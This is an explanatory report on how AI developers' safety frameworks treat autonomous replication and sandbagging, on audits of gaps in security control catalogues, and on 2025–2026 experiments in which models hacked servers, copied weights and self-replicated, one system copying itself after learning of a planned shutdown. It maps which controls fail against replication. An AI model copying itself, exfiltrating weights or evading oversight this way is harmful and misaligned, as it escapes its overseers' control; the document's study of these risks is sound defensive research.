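If the threshold was crossed by mid-July, Anthropic took about four months to recognise it. That is quick by the standards of a public catalogue, but several generations of frontier models can appear in a year. The consequences of meeting the threshold are not immediate either. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, to run ambitious security research projects, and to publish its progress subject to outside review. The policy automatically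 requires a full external review when a significantly redacted report covers a model that the company has judged to be over the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The company has so far said that its trend meets the threshold, not that any released model does, so it is unclear whether the automatic requirement applies yet.

### OpenAI's five criteria

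OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023. One of its four tracked categories was model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's systems, gather resources and improve itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) split this category. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. Autonomous replication and adaptation moved to a new group of research categories, together with long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance, for example on a safety test), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks.

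Only tracked categories have thresholds that trigger required safeguards. Once a model reaches the High level in a tracked category, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development. For research categories, OpenAI commits to working on threat models and better evaluations.

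A capability qualifies for tracking if the risk from it meets five criteria:

- It is plausible.
- It is measurable.
- It is severe.
- It is net new, so that AI adds a danger that was not there before.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so that nobody could wait for the harm and then put it right.

Autonomous replication arguably does well on the last three criteria. A model that had spread to computers around the world would be hard to withdraw. OpenAI says of the research categories in general that they do not yet meet the criteria, and that it is still developing threat models and advanced evaluations for them. This suggests that autonomous replication fell short on plausibility and measurability.

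The measurability criterion delays the tracking of new capabilities. OpenAI describes its tracked categories as areas where it has mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards. Evaluations mature only after researchers have seen a capability, agreed on what it consists of, and built and corrected tests for it, all of which adds to the lag. As a hypothetical example, if this process took 18 months and models acquired the capability in earnest after 12, the framework would have no threshold requiring safeguards for the next six months, though the company might act anyway.

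Sandbagging is new, but it is harder to track for another reason: a model that deliberately does badly on tests may also do badly on a test for sandbagging. Better evaluations could eventually solve this, but as long as a model can recognise the test, sandbagging is hard to measure, which keeps it off the list of tracked capabilities.

There is a good argument for OpenAI's criteria, because a threshold that nobody can measure gives a company no clear instruction. Anthropic's experience with automated research shows how much argument a vague threshold can cause. Anthropic had the same problem in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time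 such studies finished. A company could respond by attaching safeguards to a capability until someone shows that it is harmless, as Anthropic did as a precaution with ASL-3, whereas OpenAI's criteria put the burden of proof on those who say it is dangerous.

The companies' frameworks also track different capabilities. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic has no threshold for it, an omission that Mowshowitz calls odd "even now". OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework five months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. The three companies' lists should have grown more alike if they had drawn the same lessons from the same evidence. OpenAI changed its practices again after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

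### Google DeepMind's autonomy level

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built on critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Version 1.0 had one level for autonomy, which covered autonomous replication, the ability of a model to acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain further copies of itself on rented hardware.

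Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy level in version 2.0, nine months later. It kept levels for weapons, cybersecurity and AI research, and added two for what it calls instrumental reasoning. These cover models with enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. Situational awareness is a model's understanding of its own circumstances, which it can use to recognise when it is being tested. The revision therefore removed autonomy, one of the two test cases, and added something close to the other, recognising tests.

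A model that copies itself might still reach one of the remaining levels, for instance by using stealth to escape its developer's control. But a model that openly rented a server and started a copy because its task seemed to call for one would have met the old description and might not meet any of the new ones.

Version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels, which, judging by the name, are for capabilities that the company wants to follow before they become critical. The advantage of a middle tier over an all-or-nothing list is that a publisher that no longer considers a capability critical can move it down without deleting it. Anthropic's checkpoint and OpenAI's research categories served the same purpose for replication, although Anthropic's checkpoint lasted only until the next rewrite. The risk is that capabilities stay in the middle tier because nothing forces a decision about them.

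### Learning from evidence or loosening under competition

The companies present their revisions as the result of experience, while critics see them as relaxing promises that became harder to keep. Many of the changes fit both accounts. After Anthropic missed its three-month evaluation deadline by three days, it extended the interval to six months. Its explanation, that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly, is believable, but a company that found its deadline inconvenient would also be expected to extend it.

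Version 2.2 is harder to defend as purely the result of learning, because Anthropic narrowed a requirement just as it was about to apply. In the month it activated ASL-3, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard must withstand. It argued, perhaps correctly, that the biological threat comes from many people using an unguarded model, more probably through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The exclusion also matters for replication, because a model working inside the company resembles a well-placed insider, and the EU Code of Practice treats it as one.

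Some of the changes added checks on the company. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public risk report, although it also cut the guaranteed readership of the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic would have had no reason to add the Trust's powers or the disclosure requirement if it were interested only in loosening its commitments.

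The main dispute is about version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the earlier text of May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the existing thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that they were sufficient. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, and version 3.0 dropped that commitment. GovAI calls its first reaction "rather negative" but notes that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections.

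Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do separately from those the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low. It states that it cannot commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. It commits to delaying development only if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its main competitors are containing the risk and it has fallen behind them. It remains free to pause at other times.

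Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Thresholds proved too ambiguous to persuade governments or other companies to act. The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. And the highest levels of security might be impossible for one company to reach, since a report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable states was not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided against it because that would have defeated their purpose.

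Of these reasons, only the ambiguity of the thresholds is a lesson about AI capabilities. The others concern what rivals and governments will do. Anthropic acknowledges this, and argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this has not yet happened. Anthropic therefore gave up the commitment in anticipation of having to choose between honouring it and remaining competitive.

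*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defends it. The post points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. It also says some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. The employee had been pressing for the change for about a year, which makes it less likely that the rewrite was a hasty response to the company's admission, two weeks earlier, that it was struggling to rule out the automated research threshold.

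Some critics had said much the same about the old policy, though not as a defence. While OpenAI's framework was still in beta, one critic argued in the online discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* that Anthropic's policy did not strictly require a pause and that its presentation was misleading. If so, version 3.0 removed less protection than it seems to have, because the old policy provided less to begin with. Either way, a company is likely to be most tempted to change an if-then commitment when a model is close to the threshold.

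Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to their effects. Anthropic credits its first policy with pushing it to develop the filters that now block help with biological weapons, and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. Anthropic's chief executive calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that good practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them, and that the effect is strongest when the leading company sets the example. The softer goals in version 3.0 have also produced results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks that was meant to match or exceed all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Companies are likely to set themselves goals they can reach, although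 Anthropic had described its confidence in this one as moderate.

Competition has also weakened commitments, and both companies have put this in writing. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

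Learning is the more plausible explanation for the demotion of replication. Anthropic made the change in 2024 alongside a new threshold that has proved much more difficult for it, which a company trying to make compliance easier would not do. By Anthropic's own account, it removed the commitment to pause mainly in response to competition. Even if that response was justified, one can conclude that such a commitment gives less assurance than it appears to.

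Anthropic's offer since reaching the automated research threshold gives some idea of how much a voluntary slowdown may amount to. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to move more slowly. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop, supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the level of capability he fears. The waiting periods would then add 84 days in total.

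## Audits of what control lists leave out

A recently revised control list can still leave out something important, so researchers look for gaps by auditing the list itself. In a matching audit, coders compare a list of threats with a list of controls and record which controls would help against which threats. A threat with no matching control counts as uncovered.

Suppose the threats are password guessing, laptop theft and forged emails, and the controls are disk encryption and a limit on failed logins. The coders match encryption to laptop theft and the login limit to password guessing. Forged emails have no match, so coverage is two out of three. Real audits are much larger. One with 188 threats and 298 controls has 56,024 possible pairs, and many of them require judgement.

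In a line-by-line audit, experts read a standard and ask what could still go wrong in an organisation that followed it exactly. They work from their own experience, so they don't need a list of threats. The audit produces a count of problems, which can't be turned into a coverage percentage because there is no total to divide by.

Auditors can check whether their coders agree more often than chance would produce. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

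α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. If coders disagree on 5 per cent of items and chance would produce disagreement on 25 per cent, alpha is 0.8, which researchers usually treat as high reliability.

### Problems that remain under full compliance

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues audited three US standards line by line: the US tax authority's rules for protecting tax information, version 3.2 of the payment card standard PCI DSS, and a standard for securing the computers that run the electric grid. At least three of the six researchers audited each standard, and they dropped any issue they could not all agree on. Their level of agreement, measured by alpha, was between 0.797 and 0.815.

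| Standard | Controls | Issues | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 3 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

The tax rules let technicians restore a backup without checking whether an attacker had already tampered with it. The grid standard did not require operators to try software updates on a test system before installing them on live equipment. Most of the 148 issues, however, come from a lack of detail. The researchers classified 76 as processes with missing instructions and 24 as ambiguous wording. The tax rules, for example, require a review after any "significant change" without defining "significant" or assigning anyone to do the review.

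The general wording that helps a control last can also leave a loophole. The grid standard requires operators to limit login attempts or generate alerts, but only where feasible. That wording will not go out of date, but an operator can meet the requirement by deciding that neither is feasible. All four practitioners who reviewed the findings had seen auditors use these standards as line-by-line checklists.

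The practitioners assessed 49 of the issues. They confirmed 36 from experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three. The sample favoured the high-risk issues, so the same proportions may not hold for all 148. The practitioners confirmed 35 of the 40 issues they assessed in the tax and card standards, but only one of nine in the grid standard. The grid reviewer had helped to write that family of standards and may have been protective of it. He also pointed out that other documents in the family strengthen the same systems. The researchers had deliberately read each standard in isolation, and an audit done that way can report a gap that another document fills.

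Stevens and colleagues then tried to report their findings, but none of the three standards had a channel for doing so. They contacted the tax authority nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The organisations that assign public identifiers to software flaws declined because a compliance standard is not software. The payment card council, however, had already adopted one recommendation for version 4, on protecting the network around the systems that hold card data, and was considering others. Changes to the grid standard were years away.

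NIST offered to take the findings into account in future revisions of SP 800-53. It had a direct interest because about half of the issues in the tax rules were in a section copied from older editions of its catalogue, which it had since revised twice. When other publishers copy a catalogue, their copies can keep faults that have been corrected in the original.

### SP 800-53 matched against attack techniques

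ATT&CK is a public database of techniques that attackers use against ordinary computer systems. MITRE runs it, along with the AI database ATLAS. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* contains more than 6,300 matches between ATT&CK techniques and SP 800-53 controls. The coders started from ATT&CK's advice on mitigating each technique and looked for corresponding controls. For example, they matched AC-7, which limits failed login attempts, to password guessing.

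Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, used the mapping between version 10 of ATT&CK and Revision 5 of the catalogue. Of 188 techniques, 135 had at least one matching control and 53 (28 per cent) had none.

That figure needs adjusting before it is treated as the catalogue's failure rate. Sixteen of the 53 are things attackers do before they reach the victim's systems, such as renting servers or researching a target. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* excludes such techniques from the mapping. Without the 17 techniques of this kind, one of which did have a match, 37 of 171 remain uncovered, or 22 per cent.

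The Center also left out 9 of the catalogue's 20 families, including incident response, staff training and audit logging, because they do not directly prevent an attack. An organisation with a good incident response team may cope quite well with a technique that counts as uncovered. For the same reason, the 197 controls without a match are not necessarily useless.

The largest real gap is in what ATT&CK calls discovery, where an intruder who is already inside tries to learn what the computer is, what it runs and what it connects to. Nineteen of the 29 discovery techniques matched no control. Rahman and Williams found that 42 per cent of the criminal groups and malicious programs in the database collect basic system information, the most common of the uncovered techniques. NIST could not easily close this gap with a new entry, because legitimate users and programs need the same functions.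 An AI agent looking for somewhere to run a copy of itself would probably use them too.

A few general controls account for much of the coverage. System monitoring matched 120 techniques, secure configuration 111 and least privilege 83, while half of the matched controls had six or fewer matches. This supports the argument that general controls work better against new threats than specific ones, but broadly worded controls are also easier to match. Monitoring has the most matches even though the Center's rules exclude controls that only monitor, presumably because the coders judged that it also helps to stop attacks.

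### Counts for AI documents

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies a version of Stevens and colleagues' method to three AI documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, a UK toolkit on AI and data protection, and ALTAI, a European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read the documents, and four industry experts reviewed some of the findings. Agreement among the researchers, measured by alpha, was between 0.84 and 0.90. They identified 136 security concerns, with 78 in ALTAI, 30 in the UK toolkit and 28 in the NIST framework.

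Its headline result is that the NIST framework leaves 69.23 per cent of identified risks unaddressed. A reader could easily take this to mean that the framework covers about 31 per cent of known threats, but the audit calculated something else:

gap = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns found

The denominator counts only flaws that the auditors found in the document, so the percentage measures how serious those flaws are on average and can rise when a publisher improves the text. The audit's results table lists 17 high-risk concerns among NIST's 28, a gap of 61 per cent. If NIST fixed only the other 11, the gap would rise to 100 per cent.

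The audit's numbers are also inconsistent. No whole number of concerns out of 28 comes to 69.23 per cent, and one passage attributes NIST's counts to ALTAI. The counts in the table give a gap of about 63 per cent for both ALTAI and the UK toolkit, so the three documents hardly differ. The audit's summary, however, gives 80 per cent for the toolkit.

The audit also has a problem of scope. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* acknowledges that ALTAI and the toolkit have other purposes, and justifies auditing them for security on the grounds that many organisations use them for that purpose. But one of its examples is the algorithm that predicted British students' exam grades in 2020, which people objected to because it was unfair, not because its security had failed. The audit is more convincing on particular passages, such as the toolkit's advice to take "appropriate" technical measures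 against bias, which gives an assessor nothing to check.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from published classifications, is a better source for how much a typical document leaves out. For the first version, in 2024, its compilers sorted the risks in 43 documents into 23 kinds. The average document mentioned 34 per cent of the kinds, and the most comprehensive about 70 per cent. These documents mostly classify risks rather than prescribe safeguards, so the percentages do not measure how many risks they control. Some also had a deliberately narrow subject. Even so, an organisation that takes its threats from a single document will probably start with an incomplete list.

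### Gap analyses for AI agents

Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) report in *AGENTSAFE* that the repository has since grown to more than 1,600 risks, but they want to extend it to risks specific to agents. They also find NIST's AI framework too general for agents because, for instance, it has no measures of how well an agent resists malicious instructions or whether several agents are colluding. They use this criticism to argue for their own governance framework and do not count what NIST's leaves out.

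*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model through memory and tools to governance, and divides attacks into four classes by how they unfold over time. In a slow attack, for example, a web document corrupts an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated task weeks later. Chu sorted 116 papers into the resulting 28 cells and found no published defence in seven of them, although researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven.

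Those three cells matter most. The other four may be blind spots, or they may be combinations that rarely occur, since a grid has a cell for every combination whether or not a threat belongs in it. Chu did the coding alone, and companies do not publish everything they deploy, so a safeguard may exist even where Chu found no paper on it. Chu also found no benchmark that tests for the slower attacks, so an organisation that adopted a control against them would have no standard way to check whether it worked.

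Practitioners also see agents as a gap. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needs. Rules for what agents may access ranked third in importance, and a risk management framework for agents ranked tenth. The framework also ranked fourth in cost-effectiveness, just ahead of studying how AI systems might attack the infrastructure they run on. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services. These authors would benefit if others acted on the list. Still, the ranking suggests that these experts did not consider existing frameworks sufficient for agents.

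### Hallucination in four documents

The results of a matching audit depend heavily on the coder, as the row for hallucination shows. Hallucination is the tendency of language models to state false things confidently, such as citing a court case that does not exist. The table shows how a strict coder, who requires a control to address hallucination specifically, and a generous coder might each treat four documents.

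| Document | Closest entry | Strict coder | Generous coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | SI-15, "Information Output Filtering" | Not covered | Covered |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Control on verifying and validating AI systems | Not covered | Covered |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Names the risk and suggests actions | Covered | Covered |
| OWASP Top 10 for language models | "Misinformation" | Covered | Covered |

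SI-15 requires an organisation to check that a program's output is consistent with the expected content. NIST had database attacks in mind, where a successful attack makes the program return something odd. An invented court case looks exactly like the expected content, so such a filter would probably let it through. A generous coder could still record a match based on the wording. Two of the four documents cover hallucination on the strict reading and all four do on the generous one, but neither count measures how often a model will still make things up.

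A coverage count gives a threat the same weight however severe the harm, so the threat's row would not change if the problem grew worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes how the worst AI incidents grew more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026.

### How far to trust the counts

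An audit that matches controls to a list of threats can find gaps only for threats on that list, which is also fixed at a particular date. MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *best defense is a security capability mapped to attack* (2024) acknowledges that the control mappings fall behind. Rahman and Williams' figure of 28 per cent therefore applies to one edition of each list. Neither ATT&CK nor NIST's taxonomy of AI attacks includes evaluation awareness, so a catalogue could cover every threat in ATT&CK and still have no safeguard for evaluation awareness.

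Line-by-line audits depend on what the readers have seen before. After the researchers had finished auditing the grid standard, their reviewer raised a problem they had missed. Smaller power stations have to meet fewer requirements, so attackers can use public information to work out which stations are less protected. Neither Stevens and colleagues nor the 2025 audit measured how many problems their readers overlooked.

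High agreement between coders doesn't show that their answers are correct. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) used language models to rate 30 public AI agent projects on 40 capabilities, such as stopping a run from continuing forever. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 overall ratings stayed the same, but when the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. People may be more consistent than language models, but alpha has the same limitation. It shows that coders who read the same text in the same way reach the same answer, which could still be wrong.

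A matching control may also offer little protection. Rahman and Williams caution that the mapping does not show whether a control stops a technique fully, partly, or only in combination with others. Taking passwords left in unprotected places has 35 matching controls, more than any other technique, possibly because no single one is enough. A control also works only where somebody applies it. The attackers who shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline, in 2021 logged in with a password that had already leaked, although SP 800-53 had long included a control on managing passwords.

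Of these errors, leaving out whole families of controls makes coverage look worse than it is, while generous matching and threats that nobody has named make it look better. Nobody has measured the size of each effect, so the 28 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what SP 800-53 leaves uncovered. Rankings of documents by such percentages are even less reliable.

Findings about particular gaps are much more reliable because they do not depend on a total. Anyone can read the tax rules and see that they did not require technicians to check a backup before restoring it, and that would still be a gap even if the auditors had missed a hundred others. The finding that organisations can comply fully and still have known security problems is also solid, since practitioners confirmed 36 cases from their own experience. The gap in discovery is solid too, because it remains after the pre-attack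 techniques are removed and has an obvious cause, which is that defenders cannot simply switch off the functions involved.

There is good evidence that vague wording causes problems. Both line-by-line audits found such problems, in six documents altogether, but the audits are not fully independent because the second team reused the first team's categories, two of which are ambiguity and missing instructions. The practitioners' confirmations are stronger evidence than the second audit's repetition of the finding. For agents, the best-supported gaps are the three cells where Chu found documented attacks and no published defence, although a single new published defence could close any one of them.

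## Tests of autonomous replication and the controls that bear on it

No control in SP 800-53 deals with AI systems that copy themselves. How much this gap matters depends on how well models can replicate and on whether controls NIST wrote for other purposes would stop them.

### Testing the components separately

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released RepliBench, a set of tests for autonomous replication. RepliBench divides replication into four components: obtaining computing power, obtaining a copy of the model's weights, setting up the copy, and keeping it running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

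The best model in the original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 families of tasks. A task counts as passed if any of ten attempts works. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on only 7 per cent of them would still score about 52 per cent (1 − 0.93¹⁰). This scoring makes sense if a model can retry unnoticed, but less so if a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

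The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. Success rates rose from less than 5 per cent for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60 per cent for two models by summer 2025. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to set up a copy of themselves and keep it running. The Institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

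Component scores can make the whole task look easier than it is. A model with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four steps, and one try at each, would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). Retries would raise that figure and defenders would lower it, so only a test of the whole sequence can show how the steps combine.

### The Fudan experiments

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai ran such a test in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They built 32 AI systems from openly available models and told each one to copy itself to another machine, without saying how. A trial succeeded if both the model and the software that lets it act were running on the target machine and answering requests. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose with size,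 from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on component tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal. Pan and colleagues point out that the companies published little about the software around their models, and that a model can fail in one set-up and succeed in another. But the Fudan task was also easier. By definition, the target was a device the system could already access, and in practice it was a container (a lightweight virtual machine) on the researchers' own server. The systems did not have to earn money or break in anywhere, and nobody tried to remove the copies.

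Another common objection is that these tests instruct the model to replicate. This matters only for some purposes, since a test of ability has to ask for the behaviour. Whether a model would copy itself unasked is a separate question. The Fudan team observed cases in which a system learned of a planned shutdown while working on something else and copied itself. The researchers had built that scenario to see whether this would happen, so those cases do not contradict the UK Institute's report of no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

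Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, count the Fudan experiments as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. They therefore rate the evidence overall as "speculative", meaning that it conflicts, not that replication is improbable. They note that neither study showed a model replicating over a long period against realistic obstacles. The review was published in October 2026, but its search for studies ended in August 2025, so the rating does not reflect the experiments of 2026.

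### Results from 2026

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told models to break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The Fudan task did not include a break-in. Only the last column of the table includes runs in which the model refused.

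| Model | Runs | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Working copy | Working copy, counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) | 16 of 59 |

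Claude Opus 4 already took control of the server every time, so all of the improvement over the following nine months was in copying the weights and setting up the copy. Setting up the copy was one of the steps the UK Institute had found difficult for models in 2025. AI companies had demoted replication in their safety frameworks before most of this improvement.

Air and colleagues gave the Claude models an open model's weights to install, because the models had no access to their own. The result therefore shows that Claude can set up a model on a server it has broken into, but not that it could get its own weights out of Anthropic. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights from a machine in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. It started from one prompt, and each copy attacked the next server until the researchers stopped the run.

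The targets were easy. Each had one simple weakness, had no intrusion detection, and stored login details for the whole server where a real application rarely would. The prompt also named the target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models.

A worm built by researchers in Canada and the UK partly avoids that obstacle. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released it on an isolated network of 33 machines in 15 runs of seven days each. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run, or 62 per cent of the network. When it reached a machine with a GPU, it installed its own language model there, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to one of those models. The worm also used public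 advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became known after its model's training ended.

The 62 per cent figure is weak evidence of what would happen on a real company's network. The researchers gave every machine a common vulnerability and wrote elaborate software to supply the model with the technical knowledge it lacked, but they also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. Copies on weaker machines cannot plan without a model to consult, so defenders who found and isolated the machines with GPUs might also disable many of the copies on other machines.

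Anthropic then looked at much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) gives the split model's speed as 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, a second. At that rate, a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes to write.

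GLM-5.2 was the only open model to complete every step in a separate test on eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, but it is larger than the small models the warning is about. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines open without a login. Without a login, the test could not show whether the programs can break into a machine, but it still tested whether they can set up a model on an unfamiliar device. A more serious limitation is that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it. The copies could not have carried on if someone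 had switched that server off.

These experiments make it hard to date the first demonstration of replication. In December 2026, SP 800-53 still had no control specific to replication, 21 months after the Fudan paper of March 2025 and seven months after Palisade's paper of May 2026.

### The components and the existing controls

The table lists each component with the SP 800-53 controls that bear on it most directly. "General wording" means the text applies regardless of who or what is responsible. "If treated as an adversary" means the control works only if the organisation assumes its own AI system might misuse its access. These are judgements, and a strict coder would mark every row as not covered.

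| Component | Case | Relevant controls | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Breaking into an organisation's server | Patching (SI-2), boundary protection (SC-7) | General wording |
| Computing power | Starting a machine on the operator's cloud account | Least privilege (AC-6), identity management (IA-13) | If treated as an adversary |
| Computing power | Renting a server with money it has obtained | None that deals with this | Not covered |
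| Weights | Copying them out of the developer's network | Information flow (AC-4), preventing exfiltration (SC-7(10)) | If treated as an adversary |
| Weights | Downloading an open model from outside the organisation's network | None | Not covered |
| Setting up | On a machine that an organisation manages | Approved software only (CM-7(5)), detecting unauthorised components (CM-8(3)) | General wording |
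| Setting up | On a rented server or household device | None that the organisation can apply | Not covered |
| Keeping it running | On a machine that an organisation manages | Monitoring (SI-4), incident handling (IR-4) | General wording |
| Keeping it running | On a rented server or household device | None that the organisation can apply | Not covered |

The catalogue covers replication best when a system copies itself onto a machine that an organisation manages, because the copy is then unauthorised software like any other. Coverage is weakest for systems that never use such a machine, and the catalogue has no control for a model that legitimately rents a server. In 2025 the UK Institute found models strongest at obtaining money and computing power.

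The two cases marked "if treated as an adversary" also depend on controls that few organisations have to adopt. NIST includes AC-4 and AC-6 only in its Moderate and High baselines, and leaves IA-13 and SC-7(10) out of every baseline. Since the baselines assume no insider threat, an organisation would have to decide for itself that its AI agent might be one.

### Three assumptions behind the controls

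AC-6 limits the access of users and of "processes acting on behalf of users". An AI agent fits this description while it does what its user asked. If it starts copying itself, it is no longer acting for anyone but keeps the same permissions, and the logs may record its actions under an employee's name. An access control can check whether an action is permitted, but usually not whether the user wanted it.

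This assumption is the easiest to fix without a new control. An organisation can give each agent its own identity under IA-13, grant it only the permissions it needs for one task, and add insider-threat controls when tailoring the baseline. If an agent's task includes creating cloud machines, the organisation would also need to limit how many it can create or have a person approve each one.

NIST's controls apply to a system that has a defined boundary and that a senior official has authorised. CM-8 requires an inventory of the components inside that boundary, and CM-8(3) requires the organisation to detect unauthorised components there. Neither would cover a copy of the model on someone else's server, so boundary controls have to stop the weights from leaving the system.

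Model weights are large, so limiting outgoing traffic can slow attempts to copy them. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests is about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit a second. If an organisation limited outgoing traffic from the relevant machines to 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take more than 26 hours. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would take about 46 days to transfer under the same limit. The limit would slow a thief, a worm or the model itself equally.

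A control on large outbound transfers would not work against a model whose weights are already public. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public site to the target instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. No large transfer then leaves the first organisation's network, so whoever manages the target has to notice the download.

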